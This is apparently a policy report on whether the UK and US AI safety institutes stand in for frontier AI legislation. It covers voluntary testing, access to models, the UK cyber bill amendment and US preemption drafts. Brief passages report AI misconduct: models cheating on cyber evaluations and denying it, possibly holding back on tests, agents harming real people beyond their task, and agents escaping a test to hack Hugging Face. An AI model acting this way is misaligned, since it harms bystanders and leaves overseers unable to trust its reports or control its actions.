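Cheating distorts scores in the opposite direction. UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026). Most did not admit it when asked.

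Then in August UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that their task did not call for. It stopped its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a statute had required those tests before every release, and only UK AISI had been able to run them, the government would have had to delay new models or waive the rule.

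These problems are substantial, but they affect some uses of a test more than others. If a model completes a dangerous task and the testers confirm from the logs that it did not cheat, it can do the task, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A failure proves much less, since the model may have held back or the testers may have prompted it badly. UK AISI accepts that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. A law could therefore require stronger safeguards or closer monitoring, for example, after a confirmed success, but never treat a failure as proof that the model is safe.

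The process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, such as a duty to report incidents, don't depend on test scores at all.

The objection that evaluations are too unreliable to support a legal duty also applies to voluntary testing. If it is right, evaluations can't reassure a minister that no duty is needed either. A government that cites an institute's results as a reason to delay regulation is already giving them a good deal of weight.

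## The case for relying on institutes instead of new law

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, told the BBC that the law should not require independent testing of frontier models before release. According to Constantin, he warned of the danger if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". The same day, Corbett (2026) quoted him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying that things were "not as easy" as passing a law.

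Supporters accept that voluntary testing does part of what a law would do, and they think it is the better arrangement for now. They argue that early rules lock in the wrong tests, that a country without frontier developers can lose access to models if it legislates alone, that voluntary work is faster and more candid, and that the possibility of a law is enough to make companies behave responsibly. Few of them oppose binding rules forever, and Reynolds's own government wants an international agreement.

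### Rules written before the harm

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, gave the political version of the first argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He reviewed two years of attempts to regulate frontier AI and asked whether safety advocates had moved too soon. He argued that a law against a future danger gives companies paperwork immediately, while voters see no benefit yet because the harm hasn't happened. Such a law also creates opponents who stay organised. He expected the opponents of SB 1047, a failed Californian AI safety bill, to be quicker and more effective the next time.

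Early campaigns for legislation can also use up credibility. Leicht thought that some decision-makers had come away with too urgent a picture of AI-designed pathogens, and that advocates lost credibility when studies suggested the risk was still limited. He saw institutes as the main success of the period because they met little resistance, built expertise and mostly stayed out of party politics. In his scheme, institutes replace legislation early on and help to pass it when a better moment comes, because their recommendations would then carry weight.

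There is also a technical argument for relying on institutes instead of new law, which is that tests and thresholds go out of date quickly. But a statute could impose the duty that Reynolds rejected, to let someone independent test a model before release, without setting a threshold.

Leicht's political point is harder to answer, but it may no longer apply. He suggested that advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible, though he granted that his view was less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrived suddenly. By October 2026, AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, which Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes as adding to the pressure on British ministers to legislate. Those incidents look much like the tangible risks Leicht had in mind.

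Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave a different reason for not legislating. Breese reports that Narayan told a Labour Party conference audience he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

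John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. A more basic difficulty is that most of the models that Britons use are trained abroad, so even a strict ban on training in Britain would not affect them. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training from its suit against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

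Some market liberals in the United States want a federal AI statute. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) assessed Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He thought a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that overrides state laws. He called a patchwork of rules costly and self-defeating. Without a federal statute, the United States may end up with dozens of state laws, whereas Britain would have no new law if it rejected a bill. Someone who wants as little regulation as possible can therefore oppose a bill in London and support one in Washington.

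### Whether legislating costs a country its models

Reynolds argued mainly that a testing law could put Britain's access to frontier models at risk. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these models, and they could decide that a medium-sized market with its own testing law was not worth the trouble. In the same interview, he said Britain would then lack the tools it needs to defend itself against other people's AI, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government had already raised the issue of access in November 2025, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking on its behalf in the House of Lords, said that its priority was "to secure UK access to the best models" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

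Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that officials worry a new regulator could make UK AISI lose its early access to American models. If they are right, a law meant to guarantee testing could end some of the testing that already happens.

The EU is the obvious place to look for evidence because it has a binding law and a much larger market. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features there, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In July Meta said it would not release in the EU its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, over data protection rules on training. The AI Act was not yet in force. These cases support Reynolds insofar as they show that large companies will forgo European customers, at least for a while, over a legal dispute, but they don't show that a duty to test a model has the same effect. It is still unclear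 whether the AI Act itself has kept any model out, and any answer would rest on a few months' experience, since the AI Office has had its full powers only since August 2026.

Britain's more recent experience complicates both sides' arguments. In June 2026 the US government issued an export directive that made Anthropic withdraw foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5. The directive came within three days of the model's release, according to the law firm DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*. The Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent review of how losing access to frontier models would affect the British economy and security, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report.

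In September UK AISI lost access as well. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The companies may have had little choice, because the White House had reportedly decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited newspaper reports that the White House was reversing that decision.

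Britain had no frontier AI law at any point in this sequence, so declining to legislate had not secured its access. Access apparently depended on American decisions about security and exports. Still, a minister who has watched access disappear and return within a few months has some reason not to give Washington or the companies another motive for withholding it. Reynolds would need to show that a testing law would be such a motive. The work of complying is unlikely to be enough by itself, since developers already have to assess systemic risks for the EU, and a British law that accepted the same documents would add fairly little.

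That possibility also weakens Reynolds's remark that no single country could pass such a law, because Britain would be acting alongside the EU's 27 members. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever a company builds it.

Narayan has suggested another way to protect access. According to the transcript of a committee hearing published by UK Parliament, he argued that Britain was best placed to "build leverage in the stack", the chain of technologies behind AI, instead of making every part of it at home. The chair then said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular models, and asked how the country could reduce its dependence. Such leverage would help because a country that supplies something the developers need is harder to cut off. If the plan worked, it would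 also make legislation safer, so it supports delaying a law more than doing without one.

### Speed and candour

An institute that works by agreement can start testing as soon as a company consents, without waiting for a bill, a consultation or a court ruling on its powers. Defenders of this approach add that engineers will show a friendly tester things they would keep from an inspector who might fine them. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, says voluntary cooperation has made UK AISI's "invaluable work" possible.

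Voluntary agreements can give evaluators more access than a cautious lawmaker would probably demand. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company can make it withhold some categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR is not a state body, but UK AISI could in principle reach a similar arrangement. However, Anthropic chose to grant this access, and its competitors need not do the same.

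When companies are candid with the institute testing their models, the testing can still be kept secret from everyone else. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The case for voluntary testing depends on companies cooperating, and an answer like this leaves Parliament unable to check whether they do, though there may be sound commercial reasons for discretion.

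A law might not end frank conversations. A company legally required to provide a model could still volunteer more than the law required. The Ada Lovelace Institute had earlier wanted Parliament to strengthen UK AISI itself, but in July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex (2026). Giving that power to a separate body might preserve some of the goodwill towards UK AISI, though the officials' fear about early access also applies to such a body.

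The Commons committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A developer that agrees with UK AISI that a safeguard is weak will probably fix it without a law, but one that disagrees can leave it as it is.

### A law held in reserve

The last argument is that a government can get much of the benefit of a law by keeping open the option of passing one, because that possibility gives companies a reason to cooperate. For example, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

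Even a faint threat of legislation might be enough to make a developer cooperate with an institute. Suppose, using invented figures, that cooperating costs the developer £2 million and that a testing law would cost it £100 million. The developer can expect to save money by cooperating if refusing would make the law more likely by more than two percentage points. The threat has no effect if the developer thinks that no law will come however it behaves, or that one is coming anyway.

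A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the better test of whether it is empty is how the government reacts when companies stop cooperating. Kelly's report that UK AISI would not get the new models appeared two days after Narayan's letter. Within weeks Britain was apparently getting its access back because the White House had changed its mind, and in December Reynolds publicly ruled out a legal duty. This is only weak evidence about how companies respond to threats, because a developer under orders from Washington could hardly have given way to London, but it is stronger evidence about whether British ministers would carry out the threat. Labour's record on its manifesto promise to bind the few companies building the most powerful models is also stronger evidence on that question. A year into the new government, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*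 found "still no AI bill in sight".

The arguments about access and threats also conflict. If a testing law would make Britain lose access to the best models, the companies know this as well as Reynolds does, and they can expect him never to pass one. For the threat to be real, ministers must believe that Britain could legislate and keep its access. A government can hold both positions only by relying on an international agreement or on someone else's threat, such as action by the EU or the US Congress.

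Ministers could make their threat to legislate more believable by publishing a draft bill and naming the event that would make them introduce it, such as a major developer's refusal to submit a model. The closest plan to this is for 2027, when Britain will hold the G20 presidency. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end.

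### The head of MI6 asks for testing before release

The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for independent evaluators to test the most advanced models before release, speaking at the Doha Forum in Qatar. Business Quarter reported, in its own words, that she proposed making such evaluation an established requirement and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicines. In Lin's account she was asking developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", so it is unclear whether she wanted a statute or a norm that every serious company would follow. She and Reynolds clearly disagree only if she meant a statute.

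Her reason, that "released models cannot be recalled," is a strong argument against waiting to learn more. It applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If researchers later find a dangerous ability in one, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. Leicht's advice is to build institutes first and legislate once the dangers are tangible. This assumes that governments can still act at that point, but they mostly can't once a model is on thousands of private computers.

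Metreweli also noted how small the testers are, comparing UK AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent annually on AI worldwide, or 0.004% (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the £2 trillion presumably goes on chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one. But a government that wants to rely on its institute instead of a law has to pay for enough staff to examine every important release.

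Open-weight models are also where Reynolds's doubts about national legislation are most convincing. Metreweli said Chinese laboratories were at the forefront of developing them. A British statute could do little to stop a company in China from putting a model online, and an agreement between UK AISI and a few American developers wouldn't stop it either. Metreweli proposed talking to Beijing. She thought Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation, even while they disagreed about much else.

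## Whether the institute held back legislation in Britain

Britain opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and three years later it still has no law on frontier models. Anyone who believes that institutes lead to legislation will find Britain the hardest case to explain, and critics should find it the easiest place to show that an institute held back legislation.

The critics cannot blame UK AISI for the Sunak government's decision against an AI law in March 2023, because the institute opened seven months later. That month's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields and chose not to put them in statute for the time being.

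The institute could still have prolonged that decision. In February 2024, in their response to the white paper consultation, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate once it understood the risks better. They had set up UK AISI to provide that understanding, so from then on the case for waiting rested partly on the institute's work being unfinished.

### The bill that Labour promised

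Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech two weeks later, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was vaguer, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government's list of bills had none on AI, but it did include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which two years later became the vehicle for the closest thing Britain has to a frontier AI law.

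Labour at first planned to have both the institute and a binding law. According to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to turn UK AISI into a regulator, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy from January 2025, the government also promised to make the institute a statutory body. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that Labour's original bill was short and would have required developers to hand over their models to UK AISI for testing. If Parliament had passed it, Britain would now be the best example for the institutes' defenders, because its institute would have learned to test models by agreement before the law made testing compulsory.

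Ministers put the bill off twice. The Guardian reported that they first held it back to stay in line with the Trump administration, because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then decided on a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay of at least a year.

Copyright was a bad subject to wait for because artists and AI developers were fighting over whether developers could train models on published work without permission. The House of Lords had just held up a separate data bill over the same dispute. It was still unsettled a year later, when a peer complained in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 that the question "continues to be kicked down the road" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Because the two subjects were joined, rules on testing a handful of frontier models had to wait for an agreement between AI companies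 and the whole of the creative industries.

UK AISI had been publishing some test results since May 2024, before either postponement. If ministers had been using the institute to calm demand for a law, they would probably have cited that work when they delayed the bill, but the reasons reported in the press concerned Washington, investment and copyright. The institute may still have made waiting feel safer, though that influence would be hard to detect.

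### The October 2026 amendment

An incident involving AI agents renewed discussion of legislation in 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether the government thought voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident or was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

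Ten days later a committee of MPs and peers asked for a new law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) has a chapter on problems with existing protections, including testing before systems reach the market and the limits of what regulators can do afterwards. The committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" for the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

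Narayan answered on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the amendments would deal with identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across essential services, and making sure serious incidents could be properly reviewed.

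The government tabled the AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it goes much further and would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models. Politicians could impose sanctions on a company that did not comply.

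These descriptions are compatible. To find out why an agent attacked a hospital's network, an investigator may need to inspect the developer and rerun the model, and a power broad enough for that can also be used for other purposes. How far ministers go will depend largely on secondary legislation still to come, and they have promised to consult industry on it.

The amendment would reach developers through their customers. The Bill covers essential services such as energy, water and health, and brings data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT into scope. If an energy company uses an AI model, Smith explains, the model and its developer could both come under the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. The government could then have a legal route to an American developer that has never dealt with a British regulator. A developer would apparently stay outside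 the Bill if no essential service used its model, but few frontier developers are likely to be in that position, since they sell to almost every industry.

A power attached to essential services lets the government ask questions about a model once it is in use there, or about to be. In December, Jonathan Reynolds rejected a more general duty, under which every developer would have to answer such questions and allow independent testing of each frontier model before releasing it.

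In August ministers had already proposed a separate power, in other amendments to the same Bill. It would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a technology supplier, or to disable or remove what they have installed, on national security grounds and potentially in secret (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The government adapted it from the law it had used against Huawei equipment in 5G networks. The power could presumably be used against an AI developer too, which would make it the closest Britain has come to a power to stop a model. However, it would bind only the companies ordered to act, and the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

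None of this was law by the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the Bill and to table a further amendment on whether it should cover government services.

Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to scrutinise it. She also argued that Britain could lose access to models because of the clause. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

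The figures don't clearly support her. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%. The EU had the AI Act, a competition law for digital platforms and a much larger body of regulation, and its figure was four percentage points higher. If regulation caused the whole difference, EU law delayed or blocked about one release in 25 that Britain got on time. Ministers may think even that is too many, particularly if the delayed or blocked releases include the most capable model of the year.

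### What the business committee found

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the fullest case for a British law. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with UK AISI. The institute appeared with senior officials on the last panel of the day, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

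The committee praised UK AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but noted that it "is not a regulator", the same words the government had used in 2023 to describe the institute's remit. The committee saw this as a problem because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. For each gap, the table shows what UK AISI can do by agreement and what the October amendment would add, based on Narayan's and Smith's descriptions of the amendment.

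| Gap | What UK AISI can do by agreement | What the amendment would add |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Measure risks, but not decide how much is acceptable | Nothing mentioned |
| No statutory power to access models | Test while the developer consents | Inspection and testing of critical suppliers |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Check claims about models it receives | The same powers, if ministers use them for this |
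| Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models | Advise | Perhaps a review after a serious incident |
| No safety evidence required before release | Produce some of the evidence | A power to make developers test |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Receive reports that companies volunteer | Reporting of serious incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing | Sanctions for non-compliance |
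| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Test the model first, if the developer allows it | Nothing mentioned |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing | Nothing mentioned |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing | Nothing mentioned |

UK AISI can partly substitute for about half of the items on the list, mostly where the missing item is information. It cannot help a person who wants compensation for harm caused by an AI system, or an engineer who fears being fired for reporting a danger, and more or better testing would not change that. An institute could most easily overstep its role in trying to fill the first gap. The committee wrote that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

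Nor did the committee think that one statute would be enough. It proposed five approaches that might all be necessary:

- targeted legislation and regulation for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

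The second goes well beyond the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour. Parliament would tell developers what result to achieve and leave them to work out how. This avoids writing a test into law that is out of date within a year. But a court would still need a way to decide whether a developer had done enough, and UK AISI's methods are an obvious source.

Byrne's committee accepted much of the government's reasoning. It acknowledged that American and Chinese firms, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. It also agreed that growth matters, citing OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. But while ministers have often treated growth as a reason to hold back from regulating, the committee presented regulation as a condition of growth. It argued that people won't adopt a technology they distrust,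 that recent incidents had damaged trust, and that Britain could earn money by exporting its skill in testing AI.

### The institute's letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day. They reported that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. In their conclusion, which Burnham read to a committee of MPs,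 they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

The letter is evidence against the idea that an institute dependent on companies' goodwill will keep quiet. Its directors said publicly that the industry's safety methods might fail, even though they still needed the industry's models. The evidence is only partial, because an institute can warn of a danger without calling for legislation, and the passages in The Straits Times single out no developer and call for no law. UK AISI had likewise stressed a year earlier, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that it did not intend to make policy recommendations, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

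Burnham took the warning to the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

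The second and third guardrails correspond to gaps on the committee's list, but G20 agreements are political commitments with no legal force. A government that signed the compact would still need domestic legislation to force an unwilling company to report an incident. Burnham could have announced such a bill for Britain, but the only legislation in the Prime Minister's Office announcement is the cyber bill.

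The plan, by contrast, gives the institute a great deal to do. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, and to AI companies for independent evaluation of their models. The Budget had put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

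G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, four years after UK AISI opened. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

For critics, this is better evidence than the postponements of 2025. Ministers had said since 2024 that they would legislate once they understood the risks. Their own institute then told them, with some urgency, that existing safeguards might not hold, and they responded with an international negotiation and more work for the institute. A week later Reynolds ruled out a testing law. The cyber amendment was already before Parliament, so the government was not relying only on voluntary measures, and a week is too short to judge its response. But if the letter does not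 meet ministers' condition for legislating on frontier models, they should be able to say what would.

### Weighing the causes

Sunak's speech of October 2023 is still the clearest example of a minister offering the institute in place of a law. Labour ministers have been more careful. In his own October speech, Narayan promised to legislate where necessary, then said "we won't look to law alone" and named Britain's institutions among the alternatives.

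Relations with the United States explain more of the delay. They were the reported reason for the first postponement in 2025, and they lie behind Reynolds's fear of losing access to models. Officials reportedly worry that UK AISI would lose its early access to models if Britain created a new regulator. A country without an institute would have no such access to lose, so UK AISI may have made legislation seem riskier to ministers. This effect is probably small compared with their concern for British businesses and cyber defences, which need the same models. American officials also cut off the institute's access that autumn, although no British law had provoked them.

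A preference for growth has lasted through every change of prime minister. A member of the human rights committee told a witness that critics accused the AI Opportunities Action Plan of "prioritising innovation at the cost of effective regulation" (UK Parliament). Lord Harper, a minister under Sunak, told the Lords in June that he did not support a single AI regulator. He said existing regulators should apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His argument did not depend on the existence of UK AISI.

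Some people who expected a law also saw reasons to delay part of it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. It noted a debate over whether to create the regulator soon or leave it to a later bill, because safety standards and the science of AI risk were still young. A testing institute can indefinitely supply material for the argument that the evidence is too incomplete to legislate. As precautions, the paper suggested that the government should publish a clear timetable for any later bill and that ministers might take interim powers in the meantime. In October 2026 the government proposed something like the interim powers, but it has published no timetable for a frontier AI bill.

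Changes of government only partly explain why Britain has not passed the AI bill. The country has had three prime ministers since UK AISI opened, and each new team needed time to settle in. But Keir Starmer had promised the bill himself, and he had two years and a large majority.

Without the institute, events in Britain would probably have gone much the same way up to 2025. Sunak would still have preferred not to legislate, and Labour would still have worried about Trump and become stuck on copyright. The institute's effect after the incidents of July 2026 is harder to guess. Without it, ministers would have had less to cite as evidence that they were acting on AI, and might have felt more pressure to pass a law. They would also have had no experts of their own to tell them how serious the problem was, and the business committee would have had to rely more on the companies and their former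 employees.

The British record therefore supports the critics less than the dates alone suggest. UK AISI helped Sunak justify a choice he had already made, and it gives Burnham something to offer while he negotiates, but no published evidence shows that it stopped a bill that would otherwise have passed. The record also gives defenders little support, because the one bill that would have made the institute's testing a legal duty never reached Parliament.

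The cyber bill may soon provide a better test. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the rules defined an incident. Ministers will have to settle those questions in secondary legislation, and UK AISI is better placed than anyone else in government to help them. If ministers use that help to write the definitions quickly, the institute will have made a binding rule work, but if they leave the regulations unwritten while it studies the matter further, critics will have their first example of the institute holding back legislation.

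## Whether federal testing is displacing AI law in the United States

American states have already passed laws on frontier models, whereas the argument in Britain is about a bill that never reached Parliament. Congress is considering whether to override the state laws. On 4 June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made CAISI, the federal testing body, permanent and given it a much larger budget. It would also have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

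The draft proposed both to strengthen CAISI and to override the laws, whereas critics elsewhere have to infer a connection between a testing body and a missing law. It also contained binding federal duties, which CAISI would have helped to administer, so voting for it would not obviously have meant voting for less regulation.

### State laws that work without an institute

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois had approved SB 315 by early June 2026. None of the three states had its own AI safety institute.

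*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all three laws share the same core requirements. Developers must write and publish a safety framework, though they may redact parts of it. They must also assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while the deadline under SB 53 depends on the incident's severity. The laws concern disasters on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

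Under these laws, developers assess their own models, and CSIS describes no duty that depends on a test by CAISI. The duties are mostly process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend.

Requirements for outside evaluation were much harder to pass. New York's bill originally included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Only Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory.

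The state laws are evidence against the claim that legislators need an institute before they can act. They also weaken the critics' case, because the states legislated even though a federal institute already existed. But the laws are limited evidence on both points. CSIS points out that the bills that became law mirror what the industry was already doing, and that the more demanding ones failed. For example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

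### What the June draft would have done

The draft's duties resemble those in state laws, with more outside checking. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also have to hire an outside auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation, to check whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it.

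CAISI would license these auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It would continue to test models and write voluntary standards. It would receive $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from the companies, and could pay experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. It would gain authority over auditors but no power to approve or refuse a model. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

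Fines could reach $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost a developer just above the revenue threshold $365 million, nearly three-quarters of its revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the same fine would be less than 2%, so the penalty would be smallest, relative to revenue, for the companies most likely to build the most capable models.

In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people and companies use AI, and laws that apply to everyone would remain in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that describes the three states' frontier laws as "federalized", meaning Congress would take over their content, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

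That description fits the frontier laws reasonably well, but not everything the draft would have overridden. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The draft would have preempted that law and told NIST to run a pilot programme that produced a template for documenting models, with fields such as the release date and the training data cutoff. A House bill with the same kind of pilot calls the resulting resources voluntary. Replacing this binding state rule with a federal template is the clearest case of substitution in the draft, and it concerns data transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

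### Who objected

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a ceiling. California can add duties to a federal floor when a new danger appears, but under a ceiling it would have to wait for Congress. Carson said that states had acted for two decades while Congress stalled.

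Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. The White House, by contrast, had doubts because it was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

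Carson and Steinhauser objected to what the states would have to give up in exchange for a stronger CAISI. Roll Call reported no objections to strengthening CAISI itself.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a heavily revised version of the draft's frontier-model provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the new version took account of criticism that the draft's preemption was too broad.

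The new clause bars states from imposing obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. State laws on training data would apparently be unaffected unless they dealt with catastrophic risk. But the barred obligations are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The June draft's preemption would have lapsed after three years, whereas the new clause has no expiry date.

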